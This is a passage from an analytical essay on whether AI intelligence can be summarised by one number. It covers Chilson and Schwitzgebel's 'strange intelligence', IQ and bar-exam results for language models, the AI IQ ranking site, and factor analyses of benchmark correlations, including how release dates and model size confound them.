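Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the search for the right weights. They are philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, and their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's. Their argument has four premises:

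1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be good at some and bad at others.
3. No way of sorting them into kinds, and no way of weighting the kinds, is the correct one.
4. To the extent that performance in different kinds is weakly correlated, a single score throws away a great deal of information.

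They conclude that nobody can reduce general intelligence to a single quantity without making arbitrary choices. If Model X assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

The second premise is hard to deny. People cannot sense electric fields in water or dodge a ball while hovering in the air. Most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea, and people would do poorly on a test of a dolphin's daily tasks.

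The sorting into domains in the third premise matters as much as the weighting. In the first section's table, B beat A by 70 to 66.7 when mathematics, writing and social judgement counted equally. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry and give each system its mathematics score for both, A wins by 72.5 to 67.5, still with equal weights. No fact about A or B determines whether mathematics is one domain or two. Oldenburg and colleagues likewise note that Legg and Hutter's weights already assume that different environments can be compared and added up.

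The fourth premise is the most open to question. For people, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on Gardner's claim that intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the positive manifold is strong evidence against that claim for the skills psychologists usually test. The premise is more plausible across species, as the nutcracker's memory for places suggests, and perhaps for machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" for minds whose strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern, and "familiar intelligence" for minds that do follow it. Both are matters of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. A strange system may be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another. Even within one domain, it may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would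 make.

A bizarre mistake on one task is weak evidence about a system's abilities elsewhere, and so is a brilliant result. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that was right about the original gets the altered one wrong. In experiments published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics took the errors as proof that the classifiers had understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Such a mistake can still be decisive for the task itself, for example when the classifier is steering a car.

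### When different weightings agree

Even if no weighting is privileged, many comparisons may give the same result under every reasonable weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly concede this when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". We could call one system more intelligent than another if every reasonable weighting ranks it higher, and otherwise leave the two unranked.

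Averaging ranks more pairs of agents than dominance does. In the toy world, a generalist that earns a reward of 0.9 in both the maze and the auction dominates neither specialist, since each beats it in one environment. But its score is 0.9 × (0.250 + 0.031), or 0.253, on both machines, so it ranks first on both. Any generalist that earns more than 8/9 in each environment would also rank first.

Correlations between domains also make different averages agree. Suppose Model X averages *k* domains and Model Y averages *k* entirely different ones. If every pair of domains correlates at *r* across the systems tested, the two averages correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The last column below assumes normally distributed scores.

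| Correlation between domains | Domains per model | Correlation between X and Y | Pairs of systems ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.34 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 0 | any number | 0 | 50% |

With correlations like those in human test scores, two models that have no domain in common still rank about 85 per cent of pairs in the same order, and most of the pairs they rank differently are systems that are close together. The third row shows that even very weak correlations produce fairly similar rankings from rival totals, provided the correlations are all positive and there are many domains. Weak correlations therefore do not by themselves make a ranking arbitrary, but they do make it uninformative. With a hundred domains correlated at 0.05, the first principal component accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance, so a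 system's total would reveal very little about its performance in any one domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the lost information in that case, but the charge of arbitrariness is much weaker.

The appeal to agreement between weightings fails for specialists with different strengths, like those in the maze and the auction. It also fails if strength in one domain tends to come with weakness in another, because the totals can then be unrelated or even opposed. Correlations found among one group of systems may not hold for a new system built differently, especially one with strange intelligence. And if every universal machine counts as reasonable, Leike and Hutter's results imply that the weightings agree on almost nothing. Somebody has to narrow the choice, most naturally by focusing on environments that people care about. The measure is then no longer universal, though it may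 be more useful.

The choice of machine can also change the size of the gap between two agents without changing their order. In the toy world, the generalist scores higher than the maze specialist on both machines, but its lead is 0.003 on the first and 0.22 on the second. Anyone plotting the two agents on a scale of intelligence would still have to choose a machine to know how far apart to put them.

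## What IQ tests and exams show when an AI system takes them

No one can calculate universal intelligence exactly, so people who want a single number for an AI system usually give it a test written for humans. An IQ test is tempting because psychologists can learn a lot about a person from it in an hour or two. It covers about ten kinds of question, and the result helps predict school grades, job performance and scores on tests the person has never taken.

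### From one score to other abilities

These predictions depend on correlations. If two abilities correlate at *r* across a population, and someone scores *z*₁ standard deviations above average on the first, the best straight-line prediction for the second is

predicted *z*₂ = *r* × *z*₁

Suppose Maria scores 130 on a vocabulary test, two standard deviations above average, and vocabulary correlates at 0.5 with spatial reasoning. Her predicted spatial score is 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation above average, which is 115. The spatial scores of people with her vocabulary score vary around 115 with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 13 points. If the scores are normally distributed, a tester can predict from vocabulary alone that about 88 per cent of these people reason about shapes better than the average person does.

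The calculation assumes that Maria belongs to the population in which researchers measured the correlation. A pocket calculator is outside that population. Arithmetic ability correlates with vocabulary in people, but a calculator does arithmetic better than any human and has no vocabulary. Whatever produces the correlation in people may not exist in a machine, so we can't justifiably use a machine's score on one ability to predict another until researchers have measured the correlation among machines.

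Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, show that the prediction can fail badly. They gave six models from 2023 and 2024 an adapted version of the WAIS-IV, a later edition of the adult IQ test described earlier. They left out the parts that require hand movements, such as arranging blocks. Clinical psychologists scored the answers.

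| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o had a verbal score of 141. For a person with that score, a correlation of 0.5 predicts a perceptual score of about 120, but GPT-4o scored 58. Only about one in a million people with its verbal score would fall that far below the prediction. Predicting one score from another can fail even between two verbal tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than 99.9 per cent of people on general information but only 9 per cent on vocabulary, although those two tests had the highest correlation in the Scottish sample, 0.72.

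These models are now old, and the gap has narrowed. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote harder tests and gave them to successive Gemini models. In one test, which has a version in words and a version in pictures, the model has to work out which shapes would balance a set of scales.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales, in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
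| Balancing scales, in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the last of these skills as largely stagnant, which fits early models better than recent ones. A model with an excellent vocabulary may now be good at visual puzzles too, but we have to test it on visual puzzles to find out.

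### A program that passed IQ tests

Programs could get average scores on IQ tests long before language models existed. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that Pritika Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project. It could continue simple series of numbers or letters, and it searched a word list for fragments that would complete two words at once. On questions it couldn't attempt, such as those with pictures, it received the score that guessing would earn on average. Someone also had to retype most of the questions in a format it could read.

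The program averaged 96 over twelve tests, scoring between 95 and 112.5 on nine of them and 84, 60 and 59 on the other three. It did worst on tests of language and general knowledge. A person with an IQ of 96 can usually hold a conversation, follow a recipe and find the way home, but the program could do none of these things.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take a specially written set of intelligence tests, starting with IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi's program had in effect already taken up the challenge. Psychologists could choose questions that the program would fail, but the tests would then measure what distinguishes people from the machines of that year. They would need new questions as machines improved.

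Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's more basic objection was that machines have no reference population. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but there is no average machine, because engineers can build machines with almost any pattern of strengths. A machine could even fail all the easy questions and answer the hard ones. A test's correlation with *g* in people also did not show whether machines would find it hard. Machines are good at arithmetic, which has a fairly low correlation with *g*, but Sanghi's program could also complete series, a task that correlates highly with *g*.

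In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo later gave six reasons against using human tests to evaluate AI. One was that when people say AI can do both A and B, they usually mean that one system does A and another does B. This objection is much weaker now, because a single language model can attempt every test in this section. The lack of a reference population remains a problem.

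### When the same score means the same ability

Measurement invariance means that the same score stands for the same ability in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the standard formal definition:

F(X | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(X | ξ = *y*)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, *g* is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation requires test-takers with the same ability *y* to have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. In a simple model, a score is

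X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the score at zero ability, λ is how much each unit of ability adds, and ε is chance. Measurement invariance then requires α, λ and the spread of ε to be the same for both groups.

Suppose α is 50 and λ is 10 for people, so that a score of 70 indicates an ability of 2. Now suppose an AI system has already seen most of the questions, which gives it an α of 68 and a λ of 1. It will score 70 if its ability is 2 and 68 if its ability is zero. The human formula gives an ability of about 2 in either case.

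A common problem is that models have already seen the test questions. The website TrackingAI gives models the Mensa Norway test, a set of visual puzzles that has been available online for years. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reported in May 2026 that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro had both scored 145 on it, a score only about one person in 740 would reach, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 141. TrackingAI also uses a private test whose questions have never been online. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on the private one. The gap may be partly because the private test is harder.

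The format of a test can matter as much as its content. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored badly when it had to define words, got 95.7 per cent on Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' multiple-choice vocabulary test. That test was supposed to be harder because it favours rare words, but the models found rare words about as easy as common ones. People find rare words harder, so the questions work differently for them than for the models. Sühr and colleagues add that changing the order of the answers can change a model's score.

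Memory tests depend on the limits of human memory. In one part of the WAIS-IV, a person hears up to nine digits and repeats them, which shows how much they can hold in mind. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the task is closer to copying. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on four such tests, with sequences of up to 1,600 items.

Tests designed for humans also don't check for mistakes that people rarely make. A bar exam, which lawyers in the United States take to qualify, doesn't check whether candidates invent court cases, because human candidates have little reason to do so. Sühr and colleagues mention that a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers in 2025 for citing cases that an AI system had made up. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat said that GPT-5.5 fails half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had already pointed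 out that IQ tests omit abilities that nearly all humans share. Anyone testing a machine has to check those abilities separately.

Even two AI models may not be comparable on the same test. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it on law, even if it got much worse at chemistry. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to call this a gain in general intelligence.

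Much of the direct testing of measurement invariance has used personality and attitude questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three language models took a standard personality test. They tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, as if a person claimed to be both talkative and quiet. Their answers passed a common statistical check for reliability but did not form the five traits the test finds in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and models with better scores sometimes behaved worse.

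These results don't carry over directly to ability tests, because a correct answer to a sum is correct whoever gives it, while a model's description of itself can be wrong. If a model solves 90 per cent of a fresh set of algebra problems, we can expect it to solve about 90 per cent of similar ones, with or without measurement invariance. We need measurement invariance when we treat the score as a sign of some broader ability that the model shares with people.

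### One bar exam score and several percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10 per cent on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of this claim. The examiners publish no official percentiles, and the figure seemed to be based on scores from the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed in July, so they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with the scores of other groups of candidates.

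| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the candidates who passed. The last two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original exam rejected his conclusion.

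The details are disputed, but the same GPT-4 answers could rank well above average or slightly below it, depending on the comparison group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the same point about "human-level" claims in general, since the human samples behind them are often small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit. For a client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer, the last row is the most relevant, and the essays are probably closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are. Martínez adds that human candidates sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

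### The case for exams

Exams still have advantages over most tests that AI developers write. They are hard, and in many fields experts have spent decades working out what a competent person should know. Exams allow comparisons over time if examiners keep either the questions or the standard the same. They also come with a human standard that people understand, such as a pass mark or a gold medal. Despite their criticism, Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank AI models usefully. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the accuracy of individual models changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues warn that this stability depends on the models having been trained on the same data, so it does not extend to comparisons between models and people.

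Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the hardest of these tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, with 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Leading models' scores on the text-only questions rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 61.4 per cent by September 2026. The early scores were low by design, because the organisers rejected questions that the models of 2024 could answer. Some of the official answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions it checked.

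Humanity's Last Exam has no meaningful human percentile, since no one person is an expert in all its subjects. A specialist might answer most of the questions in one field and almost none elsewhere. A score of 61.4 per cent therefore shows that the model has wider expert knowledge than any individual, but not that it is better than the specialist in any particular field. The exam's creators said that a high score would not by itself show that a system could do independent research.

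The International Mathematical Olympiad meets more of the conditions for a good exam. Its six problems are new each year, so models can't have seen them in training, and hundreds of the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt the same ones. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI reported its own score, based on marking by three former medallists it had recruited. The organisers said they could check whether proofs were correct, but not how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

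### An estimated IQ from twelve benchmarks

The website AI IQ combines many tests of this kind into a single number. Its creator, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, gives more than 50 language models an estimated IQ and places them on a bell curve. VentureBeat describes the method. The site uses twelve benchmarks in four areas:

- abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2
- mathematics: FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME and ProofBench
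- programming: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified and SciCode
- academic knowledge: Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond

A curve converts each benchmark score into an IQ, and the final number is a simple average of the four areas:

IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ mathematics + IQ programming + IQ academic)

Shea drew the curves by hand. He put lower ceilings on benchmarks that are easier or that models are more likely to have seen in training, so high scores on them count for less. A model needs results in at least two areas, and the site lowers the model's estimate when results are missing. In mid-May 2026 GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 131. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, had about 75.

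For a person, an IQ of 136 means scoring higher than about 99.2 per cent of people of the same age. GPT-5.5's 136 is an average of its scores on twelve benchmarks, on a scale that Shea designed to look like IQ. No representative sample of people has taken those benchmarks, so the 136 doesn't show what percentage of people the model would outscore. The rise of about 60 points since 2023 also depends on Shea's curves, and steeper or flatter ones would have given a different rate of progress from the same results.

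The averaging also differs from how an IQ test combines scores. If a person scores 136 in four areas that correlate at 0.5, their overall IQ is higher than 136, because very few people do that well in all four. The average of four such scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.625, or 11.9 points, so an average of 136 is about three standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of about 145. To make this adjustment for AI models, Shea would need a reference population of models and the correlations between their scores. Hernández-Orallo also warns that converting benchmark scores to human percentiles would not make the benchmarks comparable, because the weight of each one would then depend on how much people vary on it.

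An average of 136 could come from a model that scores 136 in every area or from one that scores 150 in three areas and 94 in the fourth. Many of the site's critics object that the average hides such differences. One commentator quoted by VentureBeat called the number nonsense because AI is "far too jagged", meaning that it does very well at some tasks and badly at others that people find no harder. Another complained of a lack of transparency. The site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but it doesn't publish the raw data or the exact formulas. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* quotes someone who was unsure what, if anything, buyers could learn from the scores.

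The site defends Shea's method as cautious because a model can't gain from having its weak areas left out, and easy tests can't push it to the top. The site also publishes a separate score for emotional intelligence, partly based on a test that Anthropic's Claude judges. To offset possible bias, Shea subtracts 200 points from Anthropic models' scores on that test before converting them. Some business users told VentureBeat or wrote online that the charts were easier to follow than a long table of results and matched their own experience.

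The defence is reasonable if AI IQ is a ranking of models on mathematics, programming and academic questions. But calling the result an IQ implies more than the benchmarks can support, because a reader who sees 136 will think of a very bright person and assume that the model also has such a person's common sense, eyesight and memory.

### What would connect an exam to the job

Even among people, exams vary in how well they predict professional work. In 2024 John Norcini and colleagues reported that a one standard deviation increase in American doctors' licensing exam scores was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of their patients dying in hospital. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that each extra point scored at the mathematical olympiad was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications later. However, a study of new lawyers in Nevada found little relationship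 between their bar exam scores and how supervisors, colleagues and judges rated their effectiveness. Martínez suggests that the bar exam is a weak guide to legal work because it covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and because practising lawyers do not spend their time answering multiple-choice questions.

For an AI system, the most direct evidence is the quality of its professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI produced these figures on its own test, and the tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary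 files, which real clients often don't provide.

Helping members of the public with a medical problem can be harder for a language model than answering questions about a written case. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The study appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better, perhaps by asking more questions.

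Neither study shows whether an exam score predicts the quality of a model's work. To find out, researchers could give several dozen models both the bar exam and a set of real legal tasks, and have lawyers grade the work without knowing which model produced it. They would need to compare models released at about the same time, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone could produce a correlation. They should also count serious errors separately, since one invented court case can matter more than ten well-written pages. If exam scores also predicted the quality of work from models outside that sample, a law firm could reasonably use the scores to choose between similar models. The firm would need new evidence when developers changed their training methods.

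## Whether AI benchmark scores reduce to one factor

Researchers study how abilities correlate among machines by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. They then use principal component analysis or factor analysis to find how much of the variation a single dimension explains.

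Even random numbers have a first component, so researchers need to know how large it would be by chance. In a parallel analysis, they repeat the calculation many times on random data of the same size, which they can make by shuffling each column so that the scores in a row no longer come from the same model. They keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of the matching components in the random data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 14 models scored on 950 metrics. The first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the real scores and 9 per cent in the shuffled scores.

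The number of models limits how low that chance figure can go. With two models, a single component accounts for all the variance, because one line joins any two points. Because *n* models give at most *n* − 1 components, the first component for 14 models must account for at least 1/13 of the variance, or 7.7 per cent, however many metrics there are. With three or four models, the minimum is so high that a large first component is very little evidence of a single factor.

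### The first studies

Ilić and Gignac (2024) carried out the largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were close copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac cut the sample to 591. They used twelve tests, on subjects including common-sense reasoning, school arithmetic, algebra, history, ethics and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

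Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, based on CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The statistical model with these four abilities failed because it gave some quantities impossible negative variances. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, which combined reading with subject knowledge, fitted acceptably. They arrived at this model after seeing the data, so it still needs testing on other language models.

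The correlations are higher than in people partly because the tests are more reliable. Half of them had 300 or more questions, which would exhaust a person, and longer tests contain less random error. Among the six tests with 53 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since nine of the twelve came from a single exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. But similarity cannot fully explain the higher correlations, because the verbal parts of a human IQ test are also alike and correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement in Gignac and Szodorai's sense.

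In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Comprehension accounted for 33 per cent of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) for 31 per cent and reasoning for 17 per cent. Measures of fit were poor, which is common with so few models, but a second statistical method grouped most of the tasks in the same way.

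The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so an analyst could put a general factor above them, as psychologists did with Thurstone's abilities. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, is a more serious problem for a single scale. Models that had received it tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict text worse (−0.50). Anyone ranking a model before and after this training has to decide which ability counts for more.

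In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models built to the same recipe at different sizes. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores on common benchmarks, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. The first was close to a plain average of the scores, the second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

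Within a family, a model's score on the first component followed an almost straight line:

score = θ × log(training compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some recipes turn training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) into benchmark scores more efficiently than others. This relationship between compute and scores is close to Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used, at least if intelligence means a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks with many steps, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

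### Newer models and benchmarks

Later researchers have found much the same with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every developer's models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the July 2026 version of that leaderboard, which by then included tests of professional work such as GDPval. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores mainly from developers' own reports.

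| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Parallel analysis supported only one dimension in each case. Zhu's 96 rows cover fewer than 96 models, because the same model can appear several times at different levels of reasoning effort.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so the benchmarks rank models in broadly similar orders. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's web page gives 17 benchmarks in one place and swaps the last two figures in another, but its newsletter confirms the numbers given here.) Most of what these benchmarks measure is therefore not specific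 to their subject, which means they have little discriminant validity.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a component analysis of a wider set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component accounted for only about half the variance. By the formula for equally correlated tests, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5, which is no higher than the average among people's test scores. The table of scores had many gaps, and Epoch filled each one with an estimate from the five most similar models. This method can make scores look more strongly correlated than they are, so one half may be somewhat too high.

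The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Principal component analysis makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so this "Claudiness" describes strengths and weaknesses relative to a model's overall level. A Claude model can score high on it and still be better at mathematics than most other models.

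### How release dates create a general factor

Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, developers improve their models at many things every year, so a sample of models released over several years will show correlations between unrelated skills.

Suppose that coding and translation are unrelated, but that developers improve both at the same steady rate. A model's score in each skill is then the sum of a date-driven part, which is the same for both skills, and a separate part that is independent of everything else. Across models, let the date-driven part have a variance of *D* and each separate part a variance of 1. The two scores have only the date-driven part in common, so their covariance is *D*, and each has a total variance of *D* + 1. Their correlation is therefore

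*r* = *D* / (*D* + 1)

If developers release models at an even pace, *D* grows with the square of the period the sample covers, so a sample spanning four years has sixteen times the date-driven variance of a sample spanning one year.

| Period covered | Date-driven variance | Correlation between two unrelated skills | First component of ten such skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 0.8 | 82% |
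| 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.2 | 28% |

An analyst who compared models from a four-year period would find a general factor far stronger than the one found in humans, even though each skill improves through separate work. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order.

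Researchers can correct for release dates by fitting a straight line of score against date for each benchmark and analysing only how far each model lies above or below the line. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu found that date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 percentage points would confirm the hypothesis about release dates, and reported the fall of 14.9 points as a failure to confirm it.

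A large general factor therefore remains after the correction, but it may still reflect something as simple as model size. At any given time, developers offer both large and small models, and the large ones tend to do better at everything. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly stands in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values learned in training. Ilić and Gignac's general factor, for example, correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54. According to Zhu, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance in Kearns's data. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

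Kearns compares three ways of getting from benchmark scores to capabilities:

- Factor analysis treats each score as the result of a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error. It leaves out size, so the largest "capability" it finds tends to be size under another name.
- The method of Ruan and colleagues relates capabilities to computing power but takes them directly from the scores, errors included.
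- Kearns's "structured capabilities" model lets size influence capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for error.

On results from a public leaderboard, Kearns's model fitted the data better than factor analysis after allowing for complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. No dominant factor remained in the model.

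This is a good reason not to treat the general factor as a discovery about how models think. The factor could still reflect a real general ability that comes from size, in which case correcting for size would remove the ability's effect too. Release dates have the same ambiguity, since newer models may do better at everything because some general ability has improved. The uncorrected correlations are the relevant ones for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, but someone choosing between two models of similar size released in the same month should expect the benchmarks to disagree more often.

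### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer's title comes from a comparison of four periods in the development of language models. Within each period, he analysed the models that had scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Most components possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
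| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 2 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 4 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 4 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 3 |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 per cent as a sign of specialisation. At first, every developer built larger models of the same kind. Later, some trained models to reason at length, and others concentrated on code or tool use. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers provide little support for it.

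The last period contains four models, which allow at most three components. If four models had random, normally distributed scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average. A result of 64 per cent could therefore arise without a general factor, or by chance with a strong one. Krakauer says in an appendix that no parallel analysis is possible for this period and describes its apparent second factor as only suggestive. He gives that factor a variance of 1.88, which can't be right on the usual scale, because four standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 4 and the first component's 64 per cent leaves only 1.44 for the rest.

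The fall from 92 to 80 per cent compares eight models in one period with seven in the next. With such small groups, a pair of benchmarks could easily correlate at 0.90 in one group and 0.73 in the other by chance. Release dates may also explain some of the fall, although Krakauer argues that they cannot because so little time passes within a period. The period with the higher figure lasted thirteen months and the next one six. If releases were evenly spaced, the variance due to release date would be almost five times as large in the longer period, which would raise its correlations.

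Ceilings on the benchmarks could also weaken the correlations. By late 2024, the best models were answering nearly every question correctly on some of these tests. When every model scores between 90 and 95 per cent, the small differences between them depend heavily on ambiguous questions and luck. The correlations then fall for the same reason that test scores predict job performance less well among people who were hired for their high scores.

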